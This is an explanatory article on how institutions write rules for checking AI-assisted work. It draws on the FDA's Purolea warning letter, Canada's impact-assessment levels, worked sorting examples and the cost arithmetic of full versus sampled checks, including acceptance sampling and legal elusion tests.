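# Verification specifications for AI-assisted work: which outputs to check, to what standard, and by whom

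## What a verification specification contains

A verification specification is an institution's binding, written rule for checking AI-assisted work. It covers which outputs staff must check before use, what a check must establish, who makes it, what record it leaves, and which AI models staff may use. Institutions need such rules because a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones. The University of Otago (2026) warns staff in its policy on generative AI that output can contain entirely false information "presented with confidence". Verification specifications are unrelated to formal verification in computer science, which is the mathematical proof that software does what its description requires.

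American drug manufacturers have worked under rules of this kind for documents written by people since the 1970s, and in 2026 the regulator applied the same rules to those written by AI.

### The Purolea letter

On 2 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). During a three-day inspection in October 2025, the firm had told investigators that it used AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a multi-step task, to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug product specifications (the limits a product must meet), its procedures, and its master production or control records (the recipes staff follow for every batch). The firm had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and lawful.

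The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces acceptable drugs. The firm told them it had not known of the requirement because it was never in the AI agent's output. The FDA recorded this answer as overreliance on AI. Purolea had by then stopped making drugs, but the agency wrote that if it resumed with the help of AI, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised person in the firm's quality unit, the department that approves or rejects what a drug maker produces.

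The case is weak evidence about AI in general. Investigators had also seen insects and leaves inside the building, and the firm had released batches without testing them for microbes. In BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, regulatory attorney James Boiani called the letter "a traditional action where AI is heavily involved". Another attorney, Kalie Richardson, similarly told Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, that the agency seems to object to the lack of review rather than to the use of AI to draft the documents, and that nobody at the firm knew enough to notice a mistake. Richardson also called the documents completely inaccurate. The FDA may well agree, but its letter lists no false sentences from them, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI gets such documents wrong.

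### What the drug rules already named

The FDA reached this conclusion under an existing rule. It charged Purolea under a paragraph of the federal regulations, in the eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The paragraph makes no exception based on who or what drafted the document.

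The rest of the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) covers each kind of document that Purolea's agents wrote. The department concerned must draft, review and approve production procedures and specifications, and the quality unit must then review and approve them. One person must prepare, date and sign each master production record, and a second person must independently check, date and sign it. The record's required contents include the weight of each component and the highest and lowest yields that staff may accept without investigating. Under the eCFR's *Production record review*, the quality unit must also review and approve the records of each batch before the firm releases it.

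The regulations therefore specified the outputs, most of the standard and the checker decades before Purolea used an AI tool. They mainly leave the firm to decide the method of review, meaning which document the reviewer compares with the draft and what counts as agreement between them. That may be good enough when an experienced colleague wrote the draft, but the gap is larger when a language model wrote it, because the reviewer has less idea where the mistakes will be.

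### How an output can be wrong

The only fault of the AI agent that the FDA describes is an omission, though the letter does not record what Purolea had asked the agent. Reviewers will miss omissions if they check a text in the most natural way, by asking whether each sentence is true. Every sentence in Purolea's procedures could have been true and the firm would still have broken the law. To find the gap, a reviewer has to start with the regulations and check where the document addresses each requirement. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), tells drug companies that they are as responsible for omissions in AI output as for errors.

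Other errors require other comparisons. Suppose a model drafts a compliance memo for a drug maker. The example is hypothetical, but the rules in it are real. The memo might cite guidance that the FDA never issued. Invented sources are the best-known fault of language models and have appeared in a court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. They are also the easiest fault to catch, since a search usually shows whether the document exists.

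Checking that a memo reports a source accurately takes longer than checking that the source exists. For example, the eCFR lets a manufacturer accept a supplier's test report on an ingredient instead of running the full tests itself, provided that the manufacturer does at least one identity test and periodically validates the supplier's results. If a memo cited this section for the permission but left out the conditions, a checker who only confirmed that the section exists would pass it. To catch the omission, someone has to compare the memo with the text of the section.

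The checker has to ask whether a source is still in force, as well as whether a memo reports it faithfully. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) replaced a guideline the agency issued in 1987, so a memo can quote the 1987 text word for word and still be wrong about what the agency now recommends.

Errors in reasoning are the hardest to detect, because every premise may be correct. For example, the regulations exempt homeopathic drugs from carrying an expiry date. A model might wrongly conclude that the maker need not assess how long these drugs stay stable, when a separate section requires a written stability assessment for them. Every citation in the memo would be accurate, so the checker could find the error only by working out the conclusion again, which requires knowledge of the field. This was Richardson's complaint about Purolea, and it is probably why Michael Davis, acting director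 of the FDA's drug centre, later asked for an "expert" from the quality unit where the letter had asked for someone authorised.

University policies tend to warn of fewer faults than this. Otago names hallucination (confident falsehood) and bias, including the exclusion of Māori and Pacific perspectives, which is a kind of omission. It tells staff to review output in full and cross-check it with other sources. That is sound advice for catching false statements, but a person can read a whole document without noticing what it leaves out.

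### The fields of a row

A specification is easiest to write and use as a table with one row for each category of output. Outputs belong in the same category, and can share a rule, if their errors are about equally harmful and about equally hard to find. The first field in each row names the category, and the second describes the check, a defined comparison of the output with something outside it, such as a source, a test or an independent calculation. Reading a text and finding it sensible does not count as a check. The next field, the standard, states what the comparison must show for the output to pass, including which errors the institution tolerates and how many.

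Two fields name the checker, who makes the comparison, and the approver, who releases the output and is responsible for it. One person may do both, but they are separate acts, and the FDA's phrase "reviewed and cleared" covers both. An approver who signs when no one has made the comparison takes responsibility for the output without any errors having been found. If nobody has to act on the checker's findings, the document may go out with known errors, which is why the drug regulations give the quality unit the authority to reject.

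The model tier limits the work to a class of AI models that have reached a stated performance on that kind of task. The Purolea letter gives no guidance on this because, as Richardson remarked to Eglovitch, the FDA addressed the outputs and not the inputs. The checker leaves a record so that someone else can later see what was compared with what. The exception states who may release an output without the check, when, and what must happen afterward. A specification includes it, even though it can look like a loophole, because people under pressure will depart from a written rule whether or not the rule allows for that. The drug regulations provide for such departures by requiring staff to record and justify each one.

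Georgia Tech's policy on AI in administrative work requires staff to verify the "accuracy, appropriateness, and reasonableness" of AI-generated information before using it. The table compares that policy with a full row for one kind of output, notices that tell students what they owe. Everything in the right-hand column is invented except the requirement to use a registered tool, which comes from the policy.

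| Field | Georgia Tech's general rule | A full row for fee notices (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Output category | All information that an AI tool generates | AI-drafted notices that tell students what they owe and by when |
| Check | "Verify", using a reliable independent source | Compare each amount, date and condition with the current fee schedule; then go down the schedule and confirm that the notice includes every charge for this group of students |
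| Standard | Accuracy, appropriateness and reasonableness | No wrong amount, date or condition and no missing charge; slips of style may pass |
| Checker | Whoever uses the information | A member of the fees office who did not draft the notice |
| Approver | The same person | The head of the fees office |
| Model tier | Any tool on the central or a local register, within its approved scope | A registered tool whose current version got at least 97 of 100 past notices fully right in the office's own test |
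| Record | Substantive decisions and actions based on AI output | The notice, the model version, the edition of the fee schedule, the errors found, the checker's name and the date |
| Exception | None; units may not exempt their staff from the Institute's AI rules | In a campus closure the head may send a notice unchecked, writes down why, and has a colleague check it within one working day |

The general rule sets a real standard. It bars staff from using any information for which they can find no reliable independent source, which would stop most invented citations. It also covers outputs that nobody foresaw, which no row in a table can do. An institution with a full table therefore still needs a similar rule as the default for outputs outside its categories.

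The policy's weakness shows when something goes wrong. Suppose two employees each send a fee notice. One read the draft and thought the figures looked right, while the other opened the fee schedule. Both can say they verified the notice for accuracy, and a manager has little basis for telling them apart because the policy requires a record of decisions but not of the check. Under the full row, the first employee has plainly not done the check. The second half of that check, going down the schedule and looking for each charge in the notice, is meant to catch omissions, and a hurried checker will want to skip it. Even a full row only states a control and doesn't show whether staff carry it out.

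### Checking outputs and testing the system

The model tier in the fee-notice row depends on a test of the model, while the check applies to each notice. An institution can easily confuse the test with the check.

Process validation, which Purolea had never heard of, is the drug industry's version of testing the system. The FDA's *Process Validation Requirements for Drug Products and Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* describes a validated process as one that, with a high level of scientific assurance, will "reliably produce acceptable product". Manufacturers get that assurance from data about the process, collected from its design through commercial production. Process data are needed because, according to the FDA's 2011 guidance, inspecting and testing the product cannot adequately assure quality by themselves. The guidance also says that even a well-designed process must include controls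 during production.

An example with invented numbers shows why an institution using AI would also want both. Suppose the fees office tests its model on 100 past notices and finds 3 with an error that matters, an error rate of 3 per cent. If the rate holds, about 30 of the next 1,000 notices will be faulty, but the test does not identify which ones, so the office also needs to check the notices themselves. If the checker catches 80 per cent of faulty notices (the detection rate), 24 get corrected and 6 reach students. Without the test, the office could not know whether a month in which the checker found nothing meant that the model made no errors or that the checker missed them. Some faults hardly show in single outputs. A model may describe one group of applicants a little more coolly than another without producing any letter that a checker would stop, and the pattern appears only when someone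 compares many letters.

Test results also become outdated. The FDA expects manufacturers to keep a process under control as materials, equipment and staff change. A vendor's update to an AI model is a similar change, and results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

Relying on a tested AI tool closely resembles relying on a supplier's test reports, which the drug regulations cover. A manufacturer may rely on a supplier's analysis only after establishing that the supplier's analyses are reliable, and it must keep confirming this. Purolea also broke this rule. It accepted its suppliers' certificates, much as it accepted the agent's advice, without finding out whether the source was reliable.

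The FDA has not settled how far a good test result should reduce checking. The eCFR requires firms to check the inputs and outputs of their computer systems for accuracy, to a degree that depends on how complex and reliable the system is. That seems to allow less checking of a system that has proved reliable, but the Purolea letter demands review of "any output". *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an article from the law firm Epstein Becker Green in the National Law Review, asks how much review the agency requires. It also points out that quality staff who may have to answer for violations have every reason not to reduce review while the answer is unclear.

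The two texts are compatible if approval and checking are separate requirements. On that reading, an authorised person must clear every AI-written document, but how thorough a comparison they make first may depend on the tool's tested reliability. This reading is sensible, but the FDA did not adopt it in the letter. In later remarks reported by the National Law Review, Davis repeated the demand without specifying how deep a review must go.

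## Listing the outputs and sorting them into categories

Before writing a row like the one for fee notices, the institution has to list what its staff produce with AI, split the mixed outputs, score each part, and group the parts that need the same check under one rule. Most of the arguments are about scores, but an incomplete list can do more harm because unlisted outputs get only the default rule.

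### Listing what leaves the desk

The list should name the work that people pass on to others, such as letters, permits, web pages and budget figures. Institutions often start from their AI tools instead, because they already keep an inventory of software. For example, Canada's federal government publishes a register of AI systems, which *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026) reports contains more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Such a register helps with buying and securing software, but it is a poor basis for checking outputs. One chatbot can write both a lunch invitation and the conditions of a building permit, and a rule for the chatbot would treat them alike.

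The scope of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the federal rule for software that makes or supports official decisions about people, also depends on how staff will use an output. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive does not cover an AI summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues. It does cover a summary of a client's information if an officer will use it to decide whether the client is eligible for a programme, even if the same model wrote both summaries.

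A practical way to build the list is to take a month of outgoing letters, published pages and committee papers and ask the people who handled each one where AI had a part in it. The list should also include internal work that colleagues will rely on.

Some documents then need splitting, because their parts fail in different ways. A legal brief contains citations, facts and argument. A clerk can look up the citations, and someone who knows the case file can compare the facts with the evidence, but only a lawyer can judge the argument. If the whole brief got the same check, either the argument would be checked too lightly or a senior lawyer would end up looking up page numbers. Parts that would get the same check from the same kind of person should stay together. Someone still has to read the whole brief, since the argument may rest on a fact that doesn't appear in the section on facts.

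### The five questions

Staff then score each part on five questions. The scale below is invented, and institutions should replace the wording with examples from their own work.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an error cost? | Some staff time | Delay or expense for someone outside | Danger, a lost right or an unlawful decision |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, with a correction | Yes, by repeating a procedure or paying | Not in practice |
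| Would someone later notice it? | Almost certainly | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Is there a source to check against? | One document settles it | Yes, but scattered or long | No, someone must judge it afresh |
| How many are produced? | Write the number per year | | |

The severity score should reflect the worst error that could plausibly occur, because the usual error is often a typing slip. The chance that someone would notice the error needs a separate score, since a serious error does less harm if the next reader is sure to catch it. Purolea's missing process validation, by contrast, went unnoticed until inspectors arrived.

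The sources behind an output determine what kind of check is possible. A larger number of outputs takes more work to check, so the institution may be able to check only a sample, although no single output becomes more dangerous.

Scorers should answer as if nobody were going to check the output. Otherwise a manager can give a letter a low score because the director reads every letter, and the director may then stop reading them because the score is low. The European Commission has rejected a similar argument under the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Under its guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

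### Canada's impact levels

Canada's directive turns answers like these into fixed levels. The government launched it on 4 March 2019, and new systems had to comply from 1 April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments on 1 April 2021, 25 April 2023 and 24 June 2025, and the 2025 text is now in force. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on fitting an American risk framework to Canadian rules.

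Before a department puts a decision system into use, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or what the department has done to manage the risks. The risk answers can add up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact on people and the environment, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The mitigation answers can add up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 points) deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels.

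A hypothetical system with 90 risk points has 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and it drops to Level II.

Appendix C of the directive then sets the requirements for each level. The table gives two of them.

| Level | Score | Peer review before launch | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
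| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert and one report | As at Level I |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert and one report | A person must make the final decision |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts and two independent reports | As at Level III |

The peer review column follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The human involvement column gives the rule in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a November 2024 draft that predates the latest amendment, proposed keeping the line between Levels II and III and adding detail on each side of it. People would take part in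 quality assurance and be able to override the system at the lower levels, and would review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness at the higher levels. Because this wording was a draft, anyone borrowing the row should copy the text of the amended appendix.

Peer reviewers examine the system before launch, so their work is a test in the sense of the previous section. Only the human involvement rule requires a person to make the final decision in each case, and it applies only from Level III up. In the example, the department's good answers about mitigation would remove that requirement by lowering the system from Level III to Level II.

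Another weakness of adding up points is that low scores on the algorithm or the data can offset severe harm to the people affected. In an extreme case that no real system would match, the highest possible scores for impact and type of decision, with zero for everything else, would total 60 points. That is 36 per cent, or Level II. An institution that borrows the Canadian method should add a rule that one bad enough answer sets a minimum level by itself.

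The levels also don't set a standard for what counts as an acceptable error, though they determine how many experts review a system and whether a person makes the final decision. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive recalled that people implementing it wanted to know "the bar that they'd need to meet", and that this had not been developed.

Most AI-assisted office work is never assigned an impact level. The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada lists research, brainstorming and drafting documents among the activities the directive doesn't cover when they have no such effect. Its *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) refers departments to a separate guide on generative AI as well as to the directive. Even after completing every required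 impact assessment, a department must still sort its ordinary letters, briefings and web pages itself.

### Ten outputs of a planning office

Suppose a city planning office lists eight documents that its staff write with AI. One is the staff report that advises the council on a rezoning, a change in what owners may build on a site. The office counts the report's three parts separately, so it has ten outputs to sort.

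Two planners agree on a sorting rule, score the outputs separately, and then compare their answers. An output is strict if its cost score is 3, or if its cost score is 2 and it scores 3 on undoing or noticing. It is light if its cost score is 1, and standard otherwise. Strict outputs with no source to check against go into a separate category called judgement.

| Output | Cost | Undo | Notice | Source | Per year | Category |
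|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report: zoning rules quoted | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 | Strict |
| Staff report: facts about the site | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 40 | Strict |
| Staff report: reasons for the recommendation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 40 | Judgement |
| Conditions attached to a building permit | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 300 | Strict |
| Public notice of a hearing | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 60 | Strict |
| Letter listing what an application lacks | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1,200 | Standard |
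| Email answering a resident's question | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2,000 | Disputed |
| Summary of public comments for the council | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 2 | 25 | Disputed |
| Notes of an internal meeting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 200 | Light |
| Background note for colleagues | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 150 | Light |

Four rules now cover most of the office's work. For a strict output, a checker compares every detail with its source before release. For a judgement output, a second planner works out the recommendation again from the facts, and how independent that planner must be of the author is a separate choice. Standard outputs, or perhaps only a sample of them, are compared with the application checklist. Light outputs get no check beyond the author's own reading, but the office should still write that rule down, because the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), accepts lighter oversight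 for lower-risk automated decisions but wants institutions to define and document oversight in every case.

If the planners had just added up the first four scores, the letter about a missing document and the background note would both have totalled 6. But an error in the letter can delay an applicant by weeks, while one in the note takes up some of a colleague's time.

The planners disagree about the emails. One scores them as light, because they are informal and the sender can correct them the next day. The other scores them as strict, because a resident who is told the wrong height limit for a fence might build it before the correction arrives. Each is right about some of the emails, so the office splits the row into two outputs. Answers about what someone may build on a particular lot, about 300 a year, are strict, and all other emails are light. If the office had made all 2,000 emails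 strict, staff would soon have stopped checking them properly.

The other dispute is about the summary of public comments. One planner calls it a reading aid, since the councillors also receive the full comments. The AI Act gives that view some support. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that, under the draft guidelines on the Act, a system that only performs a preparatory task may escape the high-risk class. But the exemption covers only systems that do not materially influence a decision, and a summary of 400 comments probably does, because few councillors will read them all. If it left out thirty comments about flooding, nobody at the meeting would notice. Canada's rule would support the same conclusion, since it counts a summary that an official sees while making a decision. The office puts the summary in the strict category, which adds little work at 25 summaries a year.

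### How sorting goes wrong

Nearly everything often ends up in the middle category. If forty of fifty outputs are rated standard, the sorting has hardly changed anything. Scorers who are unsure, or who want to avoid an argument, tend to choose the middle number. Adding up many answers makes this worse, because few outputs are bad in every respect. In the Canadian assessment, a system with the maximum score for both data and impact but zero elsewhere would get 107 of 169 points, which is only Level III.

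Replacing words such as "moderate" with facts such as "the applicant loses up to a month" usually helps, because it makes it harder to default to a safe middle answer. The office can also take two outputs from the crowded category and ask whether the same check would suit both.

Under-scoring is harder to detect because the people who know the work best are often the ones who would have to check it. Typical signs are scores just below a threshold, or scores that fall after the specification takes effect although the work has not changed. A unit may also consistently score its outputs lower than an outsider scores the same outputs.

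The Canadian assessment partly guards against this. Peer reviewers must first compare the department's answers with the available information and confirm the level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for an updated assessment, the Government of Canada tells them to stop until the department has addressed it. But Level I projects get no peer review, so a department that scores itself low enough avoids this check. The government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer, so a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower level than one that has investigated it.

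An institution writing its own rule should instead give an unknown answer the highest score until someone finds out. Each quarter, someone from outside the unit should also rescore a few outputs, mostly from the lightest category, where under-scored work ends up. Mabkhout notes that breaking an internal directive generally brings administrative rather than judicial consequences. The same applies to an institution's own specification, so management has to look for under-scoring itself because nobody else is likely to.

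Reuse causes problems even when everyone has scored the outputs honestly. Suppose a planner asks a model for a background note on parking, and the note lists 60 spaces for the car park beside the site, a wrong figure taken from an old survey. The note is rated light, and only two colleagues read it. A month later, one of them pastes the paragraph into a staff report, assuming that someone has checked it because it came from a finished document. The council then relies on the figure to decide a rezoning.

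Reused text should therefore take the category of the document it enters, and the person who moves it must make sure it gets the check for that category before release. A label such as "internal, unchecked" at the top of the note is a weak safeguard, because people copy the paragraph without it. A figure in a public document for which nobody can produce a check record is a sign that text was reused without the required check.

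Canada applies a similar rule to whole systems. A department must complete a new assessment when it uses an existing system for a different service or group of clients, but not for routine maintenance or security patches. Likewise, a planner who only corrects a note's formatting can leave its category alone, but should sort the note again if it will have new readers or a new purpose. This includes text that has already been checked, because a permit condition that was right for one lot may be wrong for the lot next door.

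### How many categories

Governments disagree about how finely to sort outputs. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced several risk levels for federal agencies with a single "high-impact" category, according to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government’s Use of AI* (2025). A single category is easy to remember and has only one boundary to argue over, but it leaves a great deal of work below that boundary unranked. OMB told agencies to set clear expectations for their staff on appropriate AI use, particularly where AI supports consequential decisions, so each agency has to work out much of the detail.

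More categories fit the work more closely. If the planning office merged its standard category into strict, and the fuller check took ten minutes longer per letter, the 1,200 letters would take an extra 200 hours a year. If it merged standard into light, applicants would find the mistakes themselves, weeks later. But each new category adds a boundary that staff can misremember or exploit. The White House presented its change as removing unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions, which is a reason to prefer fewer categories but not evidence that staff sort more accurately with them.

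A sensible limit is one category for each distinct check. Canada has four levels but only two basic rules on human involvement, so an office concerned only with those rules could manage with two categories.

Staff don't have to remember the categories if they can look up an output by name. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* do this for decision-making systems, listing those that always need an assessment and those that don't, and adding a screening step. A planning office could do the same with its documents. A clerk would look up "hearing notice" in an alphabetical list to find the rule, and would need the five questions only for an output missing from the list.

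## Deciding whether to check every output, a sample or none

When the planning office sorted its outputs, it did not decide whether to check every standard letter or only a sample. The cheapest option depends on how often the letters are wrong, how many of the wrong ones a check catches, how much an uncaught error costs and how much a check costs.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a benefits office sends 1,000 AI-drafted letters a month. The figures in this example are invented. Two per cent of the letters contain an error that matters, and checking catches 80 per cent of those letters. An error that gets through costs £400 on average, counting the recipient's losses as well as the office's. Checking a letter takes a colleague six minutes, which costs £5.

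If nobody checks, errors cost an average of £8 a letter (2 per cent of £400). If someone checks every letter, one faulty letter in five still gets through, so errors cost £1.60 a letter. The check prevents £6.40 of loss for £5, and the office should check everything. In general, a check pays when:

error rate × detection rate × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the check

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the same check prevents only £3.20 of loss and still costs £5. The break-even error rate is £5 divided by £320 (80 per cent of £400), or about 1.56 per cent. Below that rate, the office should check only a sample, to monitor the error rate, because each check costs more than the loss it prevents.

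The formula leaves out the cost of correcting errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), an economic model of a worker who hands tasks to AI, includes the cost of redoing the task whenever the worker detects an error. If rewriting a letter costs £10, each caught error saves £390 and the check is worth £6.24. The cost of rewriting hardly matters for letters, but it could for a long report that someone would have to rewrite from scratch.

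Multiplying the error rate by the detection rate gives the share of letters in which checkers find an error, here 1.6 per cent. The office can get this figure from its own records, and checking saves money if the share is above 1.25 per cent (£5 divided by £400).

This shortcut is easy to misuse, because checkers also find few errors when they are bad at finding them. Suppose 5 per cent of the letters are faulty and the check catches only a fifth of those. Checkers then find errors in 1 per cent of letters, so the check is worth £4 and the formula correctly shows that it doesn't pay. But 40 faulty letters a month still go out. The office needs a better check. One that caught 80 per cent of the faulty letters would be worth £16, so it would pay even if it cost £10. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI outputs, concludes that if nobody knows how reliable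 the human checker is, one check per output is generally not enough to work out the true accuracy. The office has to measure the detection rate separately, for example with seeded errors.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

The table gives the benefits office's monthly cost of errors and checks together.

| Error rate | Check none | Check 100 letters | Check all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £4,000 | £4,180 | £5,800 |
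| 2% | £8,000 | £7,860 | £6,600 |
| 5% | £20,000 | £18,900 | £9,000 |

Checking a sample is not the cheapest option in any row. Each check gains or loses the same amount on average, so if one is worth making, all 1,000 are.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught manufacturers quality control, reached the same conclusion about factory parts in his book *Out of the Crisis*. Under his all-or-none rule, as described in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. The manufacturer should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below.

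One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and repairing a set cost $30, so testing would break even if 1 per cent of the circuits were bad. Only 0.015 per cent were, and with 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. In another example, a department store could inspect a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500, so inspection would break even at an error rate of 0.05 per cent. The actual rate was 0.1 per cent, so the store should have inspected every transaction, though the same rate would have been too low to justify testing the television maker's circuits.

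The rule works only if the error rate is known and stable, and it assumes that inspection is perfect. If the benefits office used Deming's ratio unchanged, it would put break-even at an error rate of 1.25 per cent and so check every letter when the rate was 1.4 per cent. But a check that catches 80 per cent of faulty letters loses money at that rate.

SPC for Excel lists some further assumptions, including that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves. Deming's cost of a missed part is therefore the cost of repair inside the factory. This assumption rarely holds for office work. A letter usually gets no further test after the check, so a missed error reaches the person the letter concerns.

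A stable error rate is also hard to maintain in AI-drafted work, since a vendor can update the model and staff can start using it for new kinds of case. SPC for Excel warns that even with a stable process, "no inspection" means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process remains in control.

### What a sample can show

Suppose the benefits office wants to show that its error rate is below the 1.56 per cent break-even. If the rate were exactly at break-even and the checkers caught every faulty letter, the chance of finding no errors in *n* letters would be 0.984375 to the power *n*, which drops below 5 per cent at 191 letters. An office that checks 191 letters and finds no errors can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is below break-even. If the checkers catch only 80 per cent of faulty letters, the office would need to find no errors in 239 letters to make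 the same claim.

Vets use the same arithmetic to show that a country is free of a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* recommends testing 106 herds to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3.5 per cent are infected, using a blood test that detects 80 per cent of infections. A preliminary field study in Bulgaria had put the test's detection rate at 59 per cent. At that rate, the same formula gives 144 herds, so overestimating the detection rate makes a sample look more convincing than it is.

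Even if the office's true error rate is 1 per cent, which is low enough to justify sampling, a sample of 239 letters will turn up no errors only about 15 per cent of the time. So finding one error doesn't show that the rate is too high. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes this point about disease surveys, in which the rate is probably below the threshold if every test is negative, but a positive test doesn't show that it is above.

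If the office decided beforehand to tolerate one error, it would need a sample of 378 letters. At a true error rate of 1 per cent, a sample of that size would usually contain more than one error, and the office would need roughly 3,300 letters, more than three months' output, for a four-in-five chance of passing. A new category should therefore probably start with every letter checked for the first three months, which will give the office most of the evidence it needs.

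A sample is better at showing that something has changed. Suppose the error rate is 1 per cent and the office has settled on sampling. It checks 100 random letters a month and investigates whenever it finds three or more errors. It will have a false alarm about one month in twenty. If a model update raises the error rate to 5 per cent, the office has about a 77 per cent chance of noticing in the first month and about a 95 per cent chance of noticing within two. The sample costs £500 a month. Missing the change would cost £11,000 a month more than full checking, as the table shows.

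But sampling does almost nothing for the individual recipient. At an error rate of 1 per cent, ten of the month's letters are faulty, and on average only one of them is in the sample. Checking the sample does not help the people who get the other nine. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* states that someone would have to test every member of a population with a perfect test to be certain that it is free of infection.

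Checkers also sample when they verify a few statements in a long document. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculated how likely a document is to be sound after it passes a partial check. They assumed that half of all documents are faulty and that a faulty one contains two false claims. For a pass to make a document 80 per cent likely to be sound, a checker must verify 5 claims if the document has 10, and 40 if it has 80. A checker who verified only 5 of the 80 would pass 88 per cent of the faulty documents.

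Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the calculation by simulation, using claims from a fact-checking dataset, but they assumed that checkers make no mistakes and didn't test real AI-written reports. Real checks would probably do worse. A rule such as "verify five facts in each report" gets weaker as models write longer reports. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that institutions either check more claims in longer documents or limit document length.

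### Acceptance sampling

Sampling protects more people if the office holds the letters until it has the result. This is acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and then accepts or rejects the whole batch. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* by NIST, the American standards agency, the US military first applied it to bullets during the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to use. NIST also recommends it when full inspection would cost too much or take too long. Acceptance sampling is meant for deciding whether to accept a batch, and it gives only a rough idea of the batch's error rate.

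The benefits office could hold each week's 250 letters, check 50, and release the batch if it finds at most one error. Otherwise it would check the remaining 200. It would release about 94 per cent of batches at an error rate of 1 per cent, 40 per cent at an error rate of 5 per cent, and 8 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent. The plan would therefore be much better at stopping very bad batches than moderately bad ones, and some letters would go out several days late.

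Harold Dodge, a statistician who helped popularise inspection by sampling, wrote in 1942 that inspection should increase with the importance of what is inspected and decrease as the record of quality improves. Inspectors of military supplies later had fixed rules for this. They moved to a stricter plan if they rejected two of any five consecutive batches, and returned to the normal plan after accepting five in a row. An office can set similar rules in advance, so that nobody has to argue for stricter checks during a bad month.

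### The elusion test in legal document review

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's requests. When there are millions of documents, lawyers often use software to predict which ones are relevant, and nobody reads the rest. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the excluded documents and count the relevant ones to estimate how many the software missed.

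The order of the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), sets out a full protocol. It doesn't use the word "elusion", but it includes the test. A party that used software must draw three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review marked as relevant
- 500 documents that a human reviewer marked as not relevant
- 2,000 documents that the software excluded from human review.

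A lawyer who knows the case then reads all 3,000, mixed together, without knowing which pile each came from or how anyone marked it before. A lawyer who knew that the software had rejected a document might be inclined to agree.

The party uses the results to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. In an invented example, the review marked 100,000 documents as relevant, and the lawyer agrees with 450 of the 500 sampled, which suggests that 90,000 are relevant. Reviewers marked another 200,000 as not relevant, and the lawyer finds 10 relevant documents in the 500 sampled from that group, which suggests 4,000 misses. The software excluded a million more, and the lawyer finds 40 relevant documents in the 2,000 sampled from those, which suggests another 20,000 misses. Estimated recall is 90,000 out of 114,000, or about 79 per cent.

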